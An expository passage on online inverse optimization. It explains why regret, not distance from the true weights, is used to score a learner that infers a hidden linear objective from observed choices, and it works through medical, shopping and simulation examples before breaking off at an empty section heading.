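# Regret as the measure of success when learning an objective from observed choices

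## What does it mean to learn an objective from choices alone?

Inverse optimization tries to work out what a decision-maker is maximising from the choices they make. It reverses ordinary optimization, which computes the best decision from an objective and a set of constraints, by starting from the decisions and looking for an objective that would have made them the best ones available. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) lists uses in transport, healthcare and power systems, where analysts can record the routes people drive or the treatments doctors order and want to know the preferences behind them.

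*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with the example of a medical resident, a doctor still in training, who follows an attending physician, the senior doctor who makes the decisions. For each patient, the attending chooses among a few treatments, such as different drugs, an immediate operation, or waiting. The choice reflects some balance of effectiveness against side effects and of quick recovery against cost, but the attending seldom explains that balance. The resident sees only the choice. Over many patients, the resident wants to learn to recommend treatments that are nearly as good as the attending's choices, by the attending's own standards.

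Patients' outcomes may not be available to fill the gap. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, describe a similar case, in which a machine-learning system advises a junior doctor and a senior doctor reviews the advice afterwards. They point out that patients may not tell the practice whether a treatment worked, or may do so only much later.

### The problem stated exactly

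Describe each treatment by d numbers, its attributes, and collect them in a vector x. The treatments open to patient t form the menu X_t. The attending attaches a weight to each attribute, and the list of weights is the hidden objective c*. The attending's choice then solves the *forward problem*:

maximise c*·x over all x in X_t,

where c*·x means: multiply each attribute by its weight and add up the results. The observed action x_t is a solution, and if several treatments tie for best the attending may take any of them. The *inverse problem* is to go from the menus and the observed actions back to an estimate ĉ under which every observed action is best on its menu. Usually many estimates pass that test (doubling every weight in c*, for one thing, changes no choice), so solving the inverse problem is not the same as finding c*.

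In the online version the data arrive one patient at a time, and the learner has to commit to a recommendation before each answer. Round t goes as follows:

1. The learner sees the menu X_t, with the attributes of every option on it.
2. The learner recommends an action x̂_t from the menu.
3. The agent (here the attending) takes x_t, an action that maximises c*·x over X_t, and the learner sees which one it was.
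4. The learner updates its estimate from ĉ_t to ĉ_{t+1}, and the next menu arrives.

The hidden objective stays the same for all T rounds, but the menus need not resemble one another. In the usual model, an adversary may pick each menu after seeing all the previous rounds, so a guarantee proved in this model holds even if future patients are unlike past ones. By convention, c* and all the actions have length at most one, which just fixes the units.

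Most algorithms for this problem are *proper learners*. A proper learner fixes its estimate ĉ_t before seeing the menu and recommends an action that is best under that estimate. An improper learner may compute its recommendation from the menu and the history in any way. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) describes an improper learner that draws its recommendation at random from a list of actions, with probabilities set by a linear program, rather than deriving it from a single set of weights. The difference matters if one wants the objective itself. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proper learner provides an estimate of what the attending is optimising as well as a recommendation for this patient. An improper learner can make recommendations that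 are good by the attending's standards without producing an estimate of the objective.

### One round with numbers

Suppose the resident describes treatments by two attributes, effectiveness and mildness (freedom from side effects). The attending's weights are c* = (0.6, 0.8). The resident's current estimate is ĉ = (0.8, 0.6), so the resident overrates effectiveness.

| Treatment | Effectiveness | Mildness | Value under c* (hidden) | Value under ĉ |
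|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Drug B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Waiting | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The resident recommends drug A, and the attending chooses drug B. Compared with A, drug B gives up 0.4 of effectiveness for 0.4 of mildness, so the attending must weigh mildness at least as heavily as effectiveness. Compared with waiting, drug B gives up 0.15 of mildness for 0.3 of effectiveness, so mildness cannot weigh more than twice as much as effectiveness. The estimate (0.8, 0.6) violates the first inequality, so the resident must discard it. The resident cannot deduce any number in the "hidden" column, including the 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08 by which the recommendation fell short.

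### What the feedback leaves out

Those missing numbers distinguish this problem from *bandit* problems, in which a learner picks an action and then observes its value, perhaps with noise. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the problem with contextual linear bandits, which have the same changing menus and hidden weights. A bandit learner that recommended drug A would see a value near 0.62 but learn nothing directly about drug B, whereas the resident learns that B was best but sees no value. Standard bandit algorithms such as LinUCB need estimates of c*·x̂_t, so they cannot run on this feedback.

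However, *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (Bärmann, Martin and colleagues, 2020) calls feedback from choices stronger than bandit feedback, and in one respect it clearly is. The attending's choice compares the chosen option with every other option on the menu, and the resident sees it whatever they recommended. The resident therefore never has to try poor-looking options to find out what they are worth, as a bandit learner sometimes must. But the resident learns nothing from a menu with a single option, while a bandit learner would still observe that option's value, so neither kind of feedback provides all the information in the other.

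Sakaue also distinguishes the problem from contextual search, which came out of research on pricing. In contextual search, the learner receives a direction in advance, guesses the value of the hidden objective along it, and finds out only whether the guess was too high or too low. The resident, by contrast, does not know beforehand which comparison a round will produce. The resident learned that it was drug B against drug A only after both the recommendation and the choice had been made.

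### Two ways to keep score

Someone who knew c* could score the resident by what the recommendations cost or by how accurate the estimated weights are. *Regret* measures the cost:

regret = sum over t = 1, …, T of c*·(x_t − x̂_t).

Every term is zero or positive, because no option on the menu is better than x_t under c*. The round above adds 0.08. A recommendation that differs from the attending's pick adds nothing if the attending values the two treatments equally, and little if the attending values them almost equally. Cai and colleagues describe the sum as a shortfall "in the expert's own currency". The word "regret" comes from online learning, where it usually compares a learner with the best single decision in hindsight. Here the benchmark is the best action on each menu.

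*Parameter error* measures the accuracy of the weights as either the distance or the angle between ĉ and c*. Besbes and colleagues use the angle, which has the advantage of ignoring the overall size of the weights, since that size doesn't affect any choice. In the example, the angle starts at about 16 degrees.

An estimate can be wrong and still cause no regret. Any estimate whose weight on mildness is strictly between one and two times its weight on effectiveness will lead the resident to recommend drug B on this menu, at no regret, although the estimate may be as much as 10 degrees off. If the ward only ever saw this menu, the resident could keep the wrong weights forever with no further regret. Cai and colleagues give this as the reason to settle for regret: no data can separate objectives that lead to the same choices, so c* cannot be identified, but it is still possible to recommend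 about as well as the expert.

The resident can't compute either score because both depend on c*. Researchers instead prove bounds on regret that hold for every possible c* and every sequence of menus. The best bounds, such as Gupta and colleagues', limit total regret over an endless sequence of menus to an amount that depends only on d.

### How much a linear objective can express

A weighted sum is a less crude model of clinical judgement than it looks, because only the weights have to enter linearly. The attributes can be any known functions of the treatment. If a drug's benefit rises with the dose and then falls, for example, the attributes can be the dose and the dose squared. With weights 4 and −1, their weighted sum peaks at a dose of 2.

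Bärmann and colleagues extend their guarantee to objectives of the form c*·f(x) for a known function f. They also show how to approximate a continuous objective of unknown form using piecewise-defined attributes. Besbes and colleagues include such functions in the problem from the start and let them change from round to round. Fatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, use a known feature map that depends on both the situation and the action, and they too evaluate the learner by regret under the expert's objective.

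The weights can also vary with the patient. If the attending worries more about side effects in older patients, one can add an attribute equal to mildness multiplied by age, and the learner estimates its weight too. Bärmann and colleagues treat the general case, in which the weights depend linearly on observed circumstances and the learner estimates a matrix of coefficients.

Earlier methods mostly relied on duality theory, which requires convex menus, meaning that any blend of two available actions must also be available. This condition fails for choices such as whether to operate, because half an operation is not available. The online methods need only a procedure that finds the best action on the menu for given weights, so a menu may consist of separate points, or of whole-number decisions subject to constraints. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient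 Skipping*, notes that an ordinary commercial solver such as Gurobi can do this for integer menus. In a simulation by Bärmann and colleagues, customers on a budget made yes-or-no decisions about 1,000 goods. After 1,000 rounds, the average regret per round was below 0.01, on a scale where all the goods together are worth 1, and learning was not noticeably harder than when customers could buy fractions of a good.

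The real restriction is that somebody has to name the attributes. If the attending considers whether a patient lives alone, but the resident's list omits it, the resident can't learn its weight no matter how many choices they observe. A longer list makes such omissions less likely, but it raises d, and the bounds on regret grow with d.

### Where the problem came from

Geophysicists were the first to study inverse problems in general. In mathematical programming, interest in inverse optimization goes back to Burton and Toint's *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem* (1992). Traffic planners often assume that drivers take the shortest route, but drivers rarely weigh each road as the planner's model does. Burton and Toint took some routes that drivers use and looked for the smallest change to the model's road weights, in the least-squares sense, that would make those routes the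 shortest. The same formulation covers seismology, where the routes are the paths of earthquake waves and the unknown weights are travel times through cells of rock. Every alternative route adds an inequality, and there can be exponentially many, so their algorithm brings in violated inequalities one at a time.

*Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001) extended the idea from paths to linear programs in general. It proved that the inverse of a linear program is also a linear program if one measures the change in the objective's coefficients by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest one.

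Both papers measure an objective's distance from a prior guess, not from the true objective. They use the prior to select one of the many objectives that fit. One of Ahuja and Orlin's applications has no true objective to find, because a planner is setting road tolls so that drivers choose the traffic pattern the planner wants. Parameter error makes sense as a score only when someone actually has the objective c* and the learner is trying to estimate it. Chan and colleagues call the older approach classical because it requires an objective that fits the decisions perfectly. They contrast it with data-driven inverse optimization, where the analyst accepts that there may be no objective that fits every observation and minimises a loss instead.

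The use of regret here comes from machine learning. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied a system that presents a result to a user, who returns a better one, though not necessarily the best. They measured regret in the user's utility, even though the learner never observes a value of that utility. In 2017 Andreas Bärmann, Sebastian Pokutta and Oskar Schneider recast inverse optimization as online learning, with the agent's best action as the feedback. They obtained regret of order √T over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

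Gollapudi and colleagues independently developed the same protocol, starting from map services. The service proposes a route without data on how the user weighs travel time, traffic, turns and distance, then records which route the user drives. They called the problem *contextual recommendation*, and both names are still used for what Sakaue treats as a single problem.

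## What can choices reveal about a hidden objective, and what can they never reveal?

When the attending picked drug B, the resident got two inequalities out of it, one from the comparison with drug A and one from the comparison with waiting. Every observation has this form. If the agent takes x_t from the menu X_t, then

c*·(x_t − x) ≥ 0 for every x in X_t,

and the choice carries no other information about c*. A menu with k options yields k − 1 such inequalities. Each one gives the sign of a difference in value, never its size.

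The *consistent set* contains every objective that satisfies all the inequalities collected so far. The objectives that satisfy any single inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, describe the consistent set as the intersection of these half-spaces, which is a cone, meaning that if it contains c, it also contains every positive multiple of c. The set is also convex, so any weighted average of two objectives that explain the data also explains the data.

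A new round can rule out objectives but cannot add any. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) makes this point for an agent who faces K different environments with one objective. Each decision is compatible with a set of objectives, and the objectives compatible with all K decisions are those that belong to every set. The ambiguity therefore cannot grow with K, but it can easily stay the same.

All of this assumes that the agent optimises exactly and chooses from one menu at a time. Unknown mistakes and multi-step decisions each add further ambiguities.

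### Two menus, worked through

Take c* = (0.6, 0.8) again, write c₁ and c₂ for the two weights of a candidate objective, and suppose the agent faces two menus with two options each. (One option below is longer than the convention allows. Halving every action would fix that and change no choice.)

- From {(1, 0), (0, 1)} the agent chooses (0, 1), because 0.8 is more than 0.6. So c₂ ≥ c₁.
- From {(2, 0), (0, 1)} the agent chooses (2, 0), because 1.2 is more than 0.8. So 2c₁ ≥ c₂.

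The first choice leaves half the directions open, a range of 180°. The second narrows the range to the directions between 45°, where the weights are equal, and 63.4°, where the second weight is twice the first. The true direction is 53.1°. The resident got the same bounds in a single round from the choice of drug B, because one choice among three options can give the same information as two choices between two options.

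Besbes and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by the *uncertainty angle*, the angle between the axis and the edge of the narrowest round cone that contains the consistent set. Here it is 9.2°.

### Normal cones

The objectives that would make an option the best on its menu form the *normal cone* of the menu at that option. The consistent set is the intersection of the normal cones at all the observed actions.

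One can picture a normal cone by drawing the menu as a polygon that includes every blend of the available options. The blends don't affect the argument, since no blend is worth more than the best option in it. If a ruler is laid across the polygon at right angles to c and slid in the direction of c, the last point it touches is the agent's choice. If that point is a corner, the ruler can be tilted a little either way and still touch the same corner last. The normal cone contains all the directions that this tilting allows, so it is wide at a sharp corner and narrow at a blunt one. In the middle of a straight edge, the ruler can't be tilted at all, so only one direction makes that point a best choice.

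When linear constraints define the menu, Chan and colleagues use duality to get a more compact form. An objective makes x_t optimal exactly when it is a sum of non-negative multiples of the directions of the constraints that bind at x_t. Suppose effectiveness and mildness can each go up to 1, but their sum cannot exceed 1.5. An agent with c* = (0.6, 0.8) chooses (0.5, 1), where the limits on mildness and on the sum both bind. Their directions are (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the normal cone runs from 45° to 90°. It contains the hidden objective, since c* = 0.6·(1, 1) + 0.2·(0, 1). The analyst gets the cone from two constraints, without comparing the choice to the infinitely many other points on the menu.

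Unfortunately, we should expect to see corners. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) shows that if a bounded menu has flat sides and the objective is drawn at random from a distribution with a density, then with probability one a single action is optimal and it is a corner. The paper also shows that an action is the unique best choice only if the objective lies strictly inside the action's normal cone, which must then have full dimension. Many objectives therefore lead to the same choice, and observing that choice doesn't reveal which of them produced it.

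Observing the same decision repeatedly doesn't narrow down the objective behind it. Ahmadi and colleagues consider cases such as a patient with hypertension who records their food intake every day for months. If each record is a noisy measurement of one underlying diet, then averaging K records locates that diet with an expected error of at most 2σ/√K, where σ² is the expected squared size of the noise. But the normal cone at the true diet, which is the set of objectives compatible with it, does not depend on K. Their method therefore reports the diet together with its whole cone of compatible objectives, rather than selecting one.

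### Five sources of ambiguity

Several rather different objectives fit both choices in the two-menu example.

| Candidate objective | Values on {(1, 0), (0, 1)} | Values on {(2, 0), (0, 1)} | Fits both choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the true one | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1.2 and 0.8 | Yes |
| (6, 8) | 6 and 8 | 12 and 8 | Yes |
| (0.65, 0.75) | 0.65 and 0.75 | 1.3 and 0.75 | Yes |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 | Yes, with a tie |
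| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Yes, with ties only |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.6 and 0.6 | No |

The objective (6, 8) differs from the true one only in scale, which affects no choice. Researchers remove this ambiguity by convention. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, for instance, require the weights to form a vector of length one. The convention doesn't affect predictions of choices, but no record of doctors' choices can show whether one doctor cares more intensely than another.

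The objective (0.65, 0.75) has the wrong ratio of weights, but the inequalities have enough slack to allow it. If menus are finite and c* produces no ties, every inequality holds strictly at c*, so a small enough change to the weights in any direction changes no choice. A finite number of such rounds can therefore never determine the direction of c* exactly, though with the right menus they can make the range of possible directions very small.

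With weights (1, 1), the agent is indifferent between the options on the first menu and might have taken either, but a single choice doesn't reveal this. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, trace the problem to the subject having to name one alternative, even if they would have been just as happy with the other. Ties can also be informative. If the agent takes (1, 0) on one day and (0, 1) on another from the same menu, and both choices are optimal, then c₁ must equal c₂. This is one of the few ways to get an equation rather than an inequality from finite menus, and it isn't available if the agent always breaks ties the same way.

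The all-zero objective is consistent with any observed choices, because it makes every action on every menu optimal. Chambers and colleagues make the same point about a subject with no preferences. Requiring the objective to have length one rules out the all-zero objective.

### An attribute that all the options share

The fifth source of ambiguity requires a third attribute. If this attribute equals 0.5 for every option, the first menu becomes {(1, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0.5)} and the second {(2, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0.5)}. Its weight c₃ adds 0.5c₃ to the value of both options, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The two choices still imply c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ 2c₁, but c₃ can be any number. If the true weights are (0.6, 0.8, 0), the estimate (0.6, 0.8, 10) is 84° off and still predicts both choices correctly. The third attribute raises the uncertainty angle from 9.2° to 90°. Bärmann and colleagues use a direction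 of this kind in their counterexample to the claim that c* can be recovered.

Excluding the zero objective no longer rules out indifference either. The objective (0, 0, 1) has length one and makes every option on both menus equally good, so a learner that accepts any consistent objective of length one might return it.

No sequence of choices can determine the weight on an attribute that varies from round to round but never within a menu. A patient's age, for example, differs between patients but is the same for every treatment open to one patient. (Choices can reveal the weight on mildness multiplied by age, since that product does vary across treatments.) Choices also can't separate the weights on attributes that always vary in proportion to each other. If every drug's price is exactly twice its effectiveness, choices can determine c₁ + 2c₃, where c₃ is now the weight on price, but not c₁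 and c₃ separately.

In general, if a direction u satisfies u·(x − x′) = 0 whenever x and x′ are on the same menu, adding a multiple of u to the objective shifts the value of every option on a given menu by the same amount. The learner can find all such directions from the menus alone, so it at least knows which parts of the estimate are arbitrary.

### Why more data of the same kind cannot help

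The limit that Cai and colleagues give as their reason for settling for regret has a short proof.

Let c and c′ be two objectives that have the same set of best actions on each of the menus X_1, …, X_T. Suppose the agent maximises c and takes x_1, …, x_T. Each x_t is also a best action under c′, so an agent who maximised c′ and broke ties in the same way would have left the same record. The learner therefore cannot tell from the record which of the two objectives the agent has, however much computing power it uses. Repeating the same menus a thousand times does not help either, because c and c′ still have the same best actions on every menu in the longer list.

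Even if later menus depend on what an online learner recommends, the learner can't tell c from c′ as long as the two agree on every menu that arises. The histories under c and c′ start out identical. If they are identical up to round t, the learner makes the same recommendation in both, the same menu follows, and the agent can make the same choice from it.

If c and c′ have different sets of best actions on some menu, the agent can separate them by taking an action that is best under only one of them, but it need not do so. The objectives (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 1) differ in this way on the first menu of the example. An agent with equal weights that always happened to take (0, 1) would look just like an agent that preferred it.

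If the learner could see choices from every conceivable menu, only the scale of the objective would remain unknown. One such menu contains all actions of length at most one, which form a disc in two dimensions and a ball in more. The best action on this menu for a non-zero objective c is c divided by its length, so two non-zero objectives that lead to the same choice must be positive multiples of each other. The ambiguity caused by slack, ties and shared attributes therefore comes from the particular menus observed, and better menus would remove it.

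### Menus that would settle the direction

The round menu works because its curved boundary leaves no room to tilt the ruler at any point. Real menus sometimes have a curved part. If the attending can set a drug's dose to any value, and a higher dose smoothly trades mildness for effectiveness, the dose they choose reveals the rate at which they exchange one for the other. With two attributes, that rate gives the direction of c*. With d attributes, each such adjustable setting gives one equation when the agent chooses a value strictly between its limits, and it takes d − 1 independent equations to determine the direction up to its sign.

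With finite menus, the learner has to narrow down the objective step by step. In the two-menu example, the agent's choice from {(r, 0), (0, 1)} shows whether c₂/c₁ is above or below r. The choices at r = 1 and r = 2 put the ratio, whose true value is 1.33, between 1 and 2. The agent would take (1.5, 0) at r = 1.5 and (0, 1) at r = 1.25, which narrows the interval to between 1.25 and 1.5. Setting r to the midpoint each time halves the interval, so ten menus after the original two would reduce its width to about 0.001.

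The resident can't ask for these menus, because the available treatments depend on which patients arrive, and a ward may see similar patients for years. The problem is worse in the adversarial model, where an opponent who prefers the learner to stay ignorant may choose the menus and can keep showing the same one.

Market researchers are in a better position, and Besbes and colleagues point to them for contrast. In *choice-based conjoint analysis*, a researcher shows someone several product profiles, such as instant cameras that differ in price, styling and picture quality, and asks which one they would buy. The goal is to estimate the weights, which this field calls partworths. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, designed an algorithm that builds each question from the same respondent's earlier answers. They look for questions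 with four properties:

- No profile should be better than another on every feature. Otherwise the answer is a foregone conclusion and removes nothing from the consistent set.
- Every profile should be the favourite under some objective that is still consistent, so that any answer removes something.
- The answers should be about equally likely. If the consistent weights are equally probable and a question with two profiles splits them into fractions p and 1 − p, the expected fraction left is p² + (1 − p)². That is 0.5 for an even split and 0.82 for a split of 90 to 10.
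- The question should cut across the longest axis of the consistent set. Cutting a long, thin set lengthwise halves its volume too, but it adds precision where there already is plenty.

The fourth property concerns shared attributes. If the options within each question so far have had the same value for some feature, the consistent set is longest in the direction of that feature's weight, so the next question should vary that feature.

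Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, describe how the range of feasible weights shrinks toward a single vector as respondents answer adaptive questions. In their simulations, the method worked particularly well when respondents differed a lot from one another and answered accurately. They also used it to help design executive education programmes, with 354 respondents who each chose among four profiles at a time. The method requires someone to answer questions about products that may not exist. An attending physician might agree to do this for an afternoon, but the answers would be about hypothetical patients.

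Chambers and colleagues prove a much more general result about designed experiments, which doesn't assume a weighted sum. Their experimenter offers a subject more and more pairs of alternatives. Under some technical conditions, any sequence of preferences that fits the growing data converges to the subject's true preference, provided that preferences are *locally strict*. This means that whenever x is at least as good as y, some alternative close to x is strictly preferred to some alternative close to y. A non-zero linear objective has this property wherever attributes can vary freely, because moving x slightly in the direction of c always improves it. The zero objective lacks this property. So ties are harmless in the long run if the experimenter can keep asking about nearby alternatives.

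### The economists' version of the same limit

Economists have studied what purchases reveal about preferences since Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference theory in 1938. In this theory, the menu is a budget, meaning everything a shopper could afford at current prices. If the shopper buys x when y was affordable, economists call x *revealed preferred* to y. They call it strictly revealed preferred if y was cheaper than x, because the shopper could have bought y and had money left over.

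The central result, Afriat's theorem of 1967, is that some continuous and increasing utility function accounts for a set of purchases if and only if the purchases contain no cycle of revealed preference with a strict step (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Suppose loaves cost 2 and apples cost 1, and a shopper buys two loaves for 4 when two apples would have cost 2. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two apples for 4 when two loaves would have cost 2. Each purchase is revealed strictly preferred to the other, which makes a cycle, so no increasing utility function fits.

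The theorem gives the conditions under which a utility function can explain the observed purchases. That function is never unique, since any increasing transformation of it (its cube, for instance) leads to the same purchases. Utility functions that fit the same purchases can also represent different preferences. Chambers and colleagues note that the concavity of utility, which roughly means diminishing returns, can't be tested in Afriat's setting. They also note that work on recovering preferences from such data, by Hal Varian in 1982 and others since, mostly puts bounds on the set of preferences that fit.

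A linear objective is far more restrictive, so a learner who assumes linearity can hope to recover everything about the objective except its scale. The two-menu example is a small consumer problem. A shopper has one unit of money and places weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two goods. When both goods cost 1, the shopper buys the second. When the price of the first drops to 0.5, the shopper buys two units of it instead. The shopper would switch when the first good costs 0.75, but these purchases show only that the switching price is between 0.5 and 1. To narrow that range, an economist has to wait for a price inside it.

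In the limit, choices can identify a unique preference. Chambers and colleagues cite a 1978 result by Andreu Mas-Colell that, under certain regularity conditions, preferences that fit an ever richer series of purchases converge to the one preference that accounts for all of the shopper's demand. But the economist depends on the market for prices, much as the resident depends on the ward for patients.

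### What the choices do settle

Assumptions can partly make up for what choices don't reveal. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example in which an agent minimises a weighted sum of two quantities and could lower the second one freely, but doesn't. That rules out a positive weight on the second quantity. If the analyst also assumes that no weight is negative and that the weights add up to one, the only objective left puts all the weight on the first quantity. Without these assumptions, the choice is compatible with a two-dimensional cone of weights. An analyst who reports the unique answer should probably say how much of it came from the assumptions.

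For many purposes the gap doesn't need filling. After the two menus in the example, suppose the next menu is {(3, 0), (0, 1)}. Every non-zero objective in the consistent set has c₂ ≤ 2c₁, and therefore c₂ < 3c₁, so (3, 0) is optimal under all of them. On {(1.5, 0), (0, 1)}, the optimal action depends on which consistent objective is the true one, so the resident has to guess. Past choices identify an optimal action on a new menu when that action is optimal under every objective in the consistent set, that is, when the whole consistent set fits inside one of the new menu's normal cones.

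*Deciding When to Decide* similarly observes that identifying the objective is sufficient, but not necessary, to predict uniquely what an agent will lose in a new environment. *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?* (2025) turns this into a criterion for planners who can gather data about unknown costs. The data suffice if any two cost vectors that they fail to separate lead to the same optimal decisions. Which directions of the cost vector matter then depends on the feasible actions and on what the planner already knew. By that criterion, the weight on the shared third attribute is irrelevant as long as every new menu holds the attribute constant. Once the attribute varies within a menu, the weight matters, and the earlier choices give the resident no information about it.

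## Why not score the learner by its distance from the true objective?

Parameter error is a poor score if even one attribute's weight never affects a choice. Bärmann and colleagues give an example with two attributes. The hidden objective is c* = (0, 1), and every option on every menu has a first attribute of zero. The learner's estimate is always (1 − ε, ε), where ε is a small positive number. This estimate is far from c*, but because the first attribute is always zero, the learner ranks the options by the second attribute alone, just as the agent does. Its recommendations are therefore optimal in every round.

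Bärmann and colleagues measure distance by the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute differences between the weights. Here it equals 2(1 − ε), which approaches 2 as ε shrinks. That is the largest possible distance between two objectives with non-negative weights that sum to one, so the estimate is almost as far from the true objective as possible, yet it causes no regret.

In the example, the learner also fails a weaker test, which is to predict how much the agent's choice is worth. If the only option on the menu is (0, 1), it is worth 1 to the agent but ε under the estimate. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, define an "identifiability loss", the squared gap between the true and the estimated value of an action. They point out that it is useful only in simulations, where the analyst has chosen the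 objective and can check a method against it.

Choices from these menus can't distinguish (0, 1) from (1 − ε, ε). The two are 2(1 − ε) apart, so any estimate is at least 1 − ε away from one of them. No learner can therefore guarantee a small parameter error on every sequence of menus, but ranking the options by the second attribute gives zero regret under both objectives.

### A thousand goods

That example is artificial, since real attributes usually vary at least a little. Bärmann and colleagues ran a more natural test, a simulation of shoppers choosing among 1,000 goods. Average regret fell below 0.01 after 1,000 rounds, but the learned utilities did not converge to the true ones, and the 1-norm distance between them levelled off at about 0.1. Bärmann and colleagues say this happened because many objectives fit the same purchases.

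This is weaker evidence than the two-attribute example because it comes from a single simulated instance and a distance of 0.1 is fairly small. In a companion experiment with 50 goods, Bärmann and colleagues drew the utilities uniformly between 1 and 1,000 and rescaled them to sum to one. If they did the same here, the algorithm started with equal weights about 0.5 from the truth and removed roughly four-fifths of that error. It is also hard to tell whether the distance had stopped falling permanently, because there were as many unknown utilities as rounds.

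### Small parameter error guarantees small regret

The implication does hold in the other direction. Take the regret of one round, written here without the subscript t as c*·(x − x̂). Because x̂ is best under the estimate ĉ, the quantity ĉ·(x̂ − x) is zero or positive, and adding it can only increase the total:

c*·(x − x̂) ≤ c*·(x − x̂) + ĉ·(x̂ − x) = (c* − ĉ)·(x − x̂) ≤ ‖c* − ĉ‖ · ‖x − x̂‖.

The double bars denote ordinary length, and the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So the regret of a round is at most the parameter distance times the distance between the two actions. Each action has length at most 1, so the two are at most 2 apart. A learner whose estimate is within 0.01 of c* therefore loses at most 0.02 per round, whatever the menu.

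In the round where the resident recommended drug A and the attending chose drug B, the estimate (0.8, 0.6) was 0.283 from the true objective c* = (0.6, 0.8), and the two drugs were 0.566 apart. Multiplying these distances gives a bound of 0.16, twice the actual regret of 0.08.

The bound applies to each round separately. A learner that stopped improving at a distance of 0.01 might lose 0.02 in every round, or 20 over 1,000 rounds. Total regret stays bounded only if the error shrinks or the menus are ones where it rarely matters.

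The converse fails for two reasons. First, only the part of c* − ĉ along x − x̂ contributes to the middle expression, so an error at right angles to x − x̂ adds nothing. Second, if the error doesn't change the recommendation, x − x̂ is zero and so is the regret, however large the error.

The shopper example shows how loose the bound can be. In the 1-norm, the bound on regret per round is the parameter distance times the largest difference in any single attribute, which is 1 for yes-or-no decisions. A distance of 0.1 therefore allows a regret of up to 0.1 per round. The average regret was less than 0.01, even including the early rounds, when the estimate was worse.

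### Equal distance, unequal regret

*A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (Li, Wu and Mao, 2025) reports both parameter error and regret, so readers can check how often the two measures disagree. In two particularly informative simulations, the learner sees the agent's decisions with random noise added.

In the first simulation, the agent sets ten dials, each anywhere between −1 and 1. For each dial, it tries to minimize the product of the setting, a hidden weight and a known number that changes at random from round to round. The best setting is always −1 or 1, depending only on the signs of the weight and the known number. Choices can therefore reveal the signs of the ten weights but nothing about their sizes.

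In the second, the agent can spend up to three units of effort on ten activities. Each unit spent on an activity has a cost equal to a hidden 0.5 plus a known random number between −1 and 1. The agent puts all three units into the activity with the lowest cost if that cost is negative, and otherwise does nothing. The known numbers fix the scale here, so the sizes of the hidden costs do matter.

These are the average results with 1,000 observations:

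| Method | Dials: parameter error | Dials: regret | Activities: parameter error | Activities: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenchel-Young loss (Li and colleagues' method) | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Suboptimality loss | 5.50 | 0.00 | 4.56 | 0.03 |
| Loss based on violated optimality conditions | 5.50 | 2.75 | 4.96 | 0.96 |
| Smoothing the decisions, then fitting | 5.50 | 2.75 | 2.59 | 0.11 |

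Three methods have exactly the same parameter error on the dials because all three shrank the weights almost to zero. But the suboptimality loss got the sign of every weight right and had no regret, while the other two had a regret of 2.75 per round, the average for an agent that sets each dial by coin flip. When Li and colleagues removed the noise, a fifth method had a parameter error of about 31 and still had no regret.

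Requiring every estimate to have length one would remove the part of the problem caused by scale, but the relative sizes of the weights would remain free. With these true weights, an estimate can have all ten signs right and still point almost 74° away from them.

In the activities example, the direction of an error can matter more than its size. Suppose one learner estimates every hidden cost as 0 and another estimates every hidden cost as 1. Both are at a distance of 5 from the truth. The first makes the same choice as the agent except when even the cheapest activity isn't worth doing, which is rare with ten to choose from. Its average loss is about 0.02 per round. The second never finds an activity worth doing, so it forgoes the agent's entire gain, about 0.98 per round. The second and third rows of the table closely match these two cases.

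Parameter error and regret can also rank methods in opposite orders. On the activities, smoothing came much closer to the true costs than the suboptimality loss did, but had almost four times the regret. Parameter error can also make a method look worse with more data even as its regret improves. As the sample grew from 50 to 1,000, the parameter error of the suboptimality loss rose from 3.81 to 4.56, while its regret fell from 0.08 to 0.03.

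Sometimes there are no true weights to compare with. Li and colleagues also modelled travel times between 45 census tracts in downtown Los Angeles as a linear function of twelve features, such as wind speed and visibility. No such function fits real traffic exactly. Relative regret can still be computed, because the data include the actual travel times. With two years of data, it was 0.84% for their method and between 3% and 31% for the other four. Regret can also score improper learners, which may not produce an estimate to compare with c*.

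### When the estimate does converge

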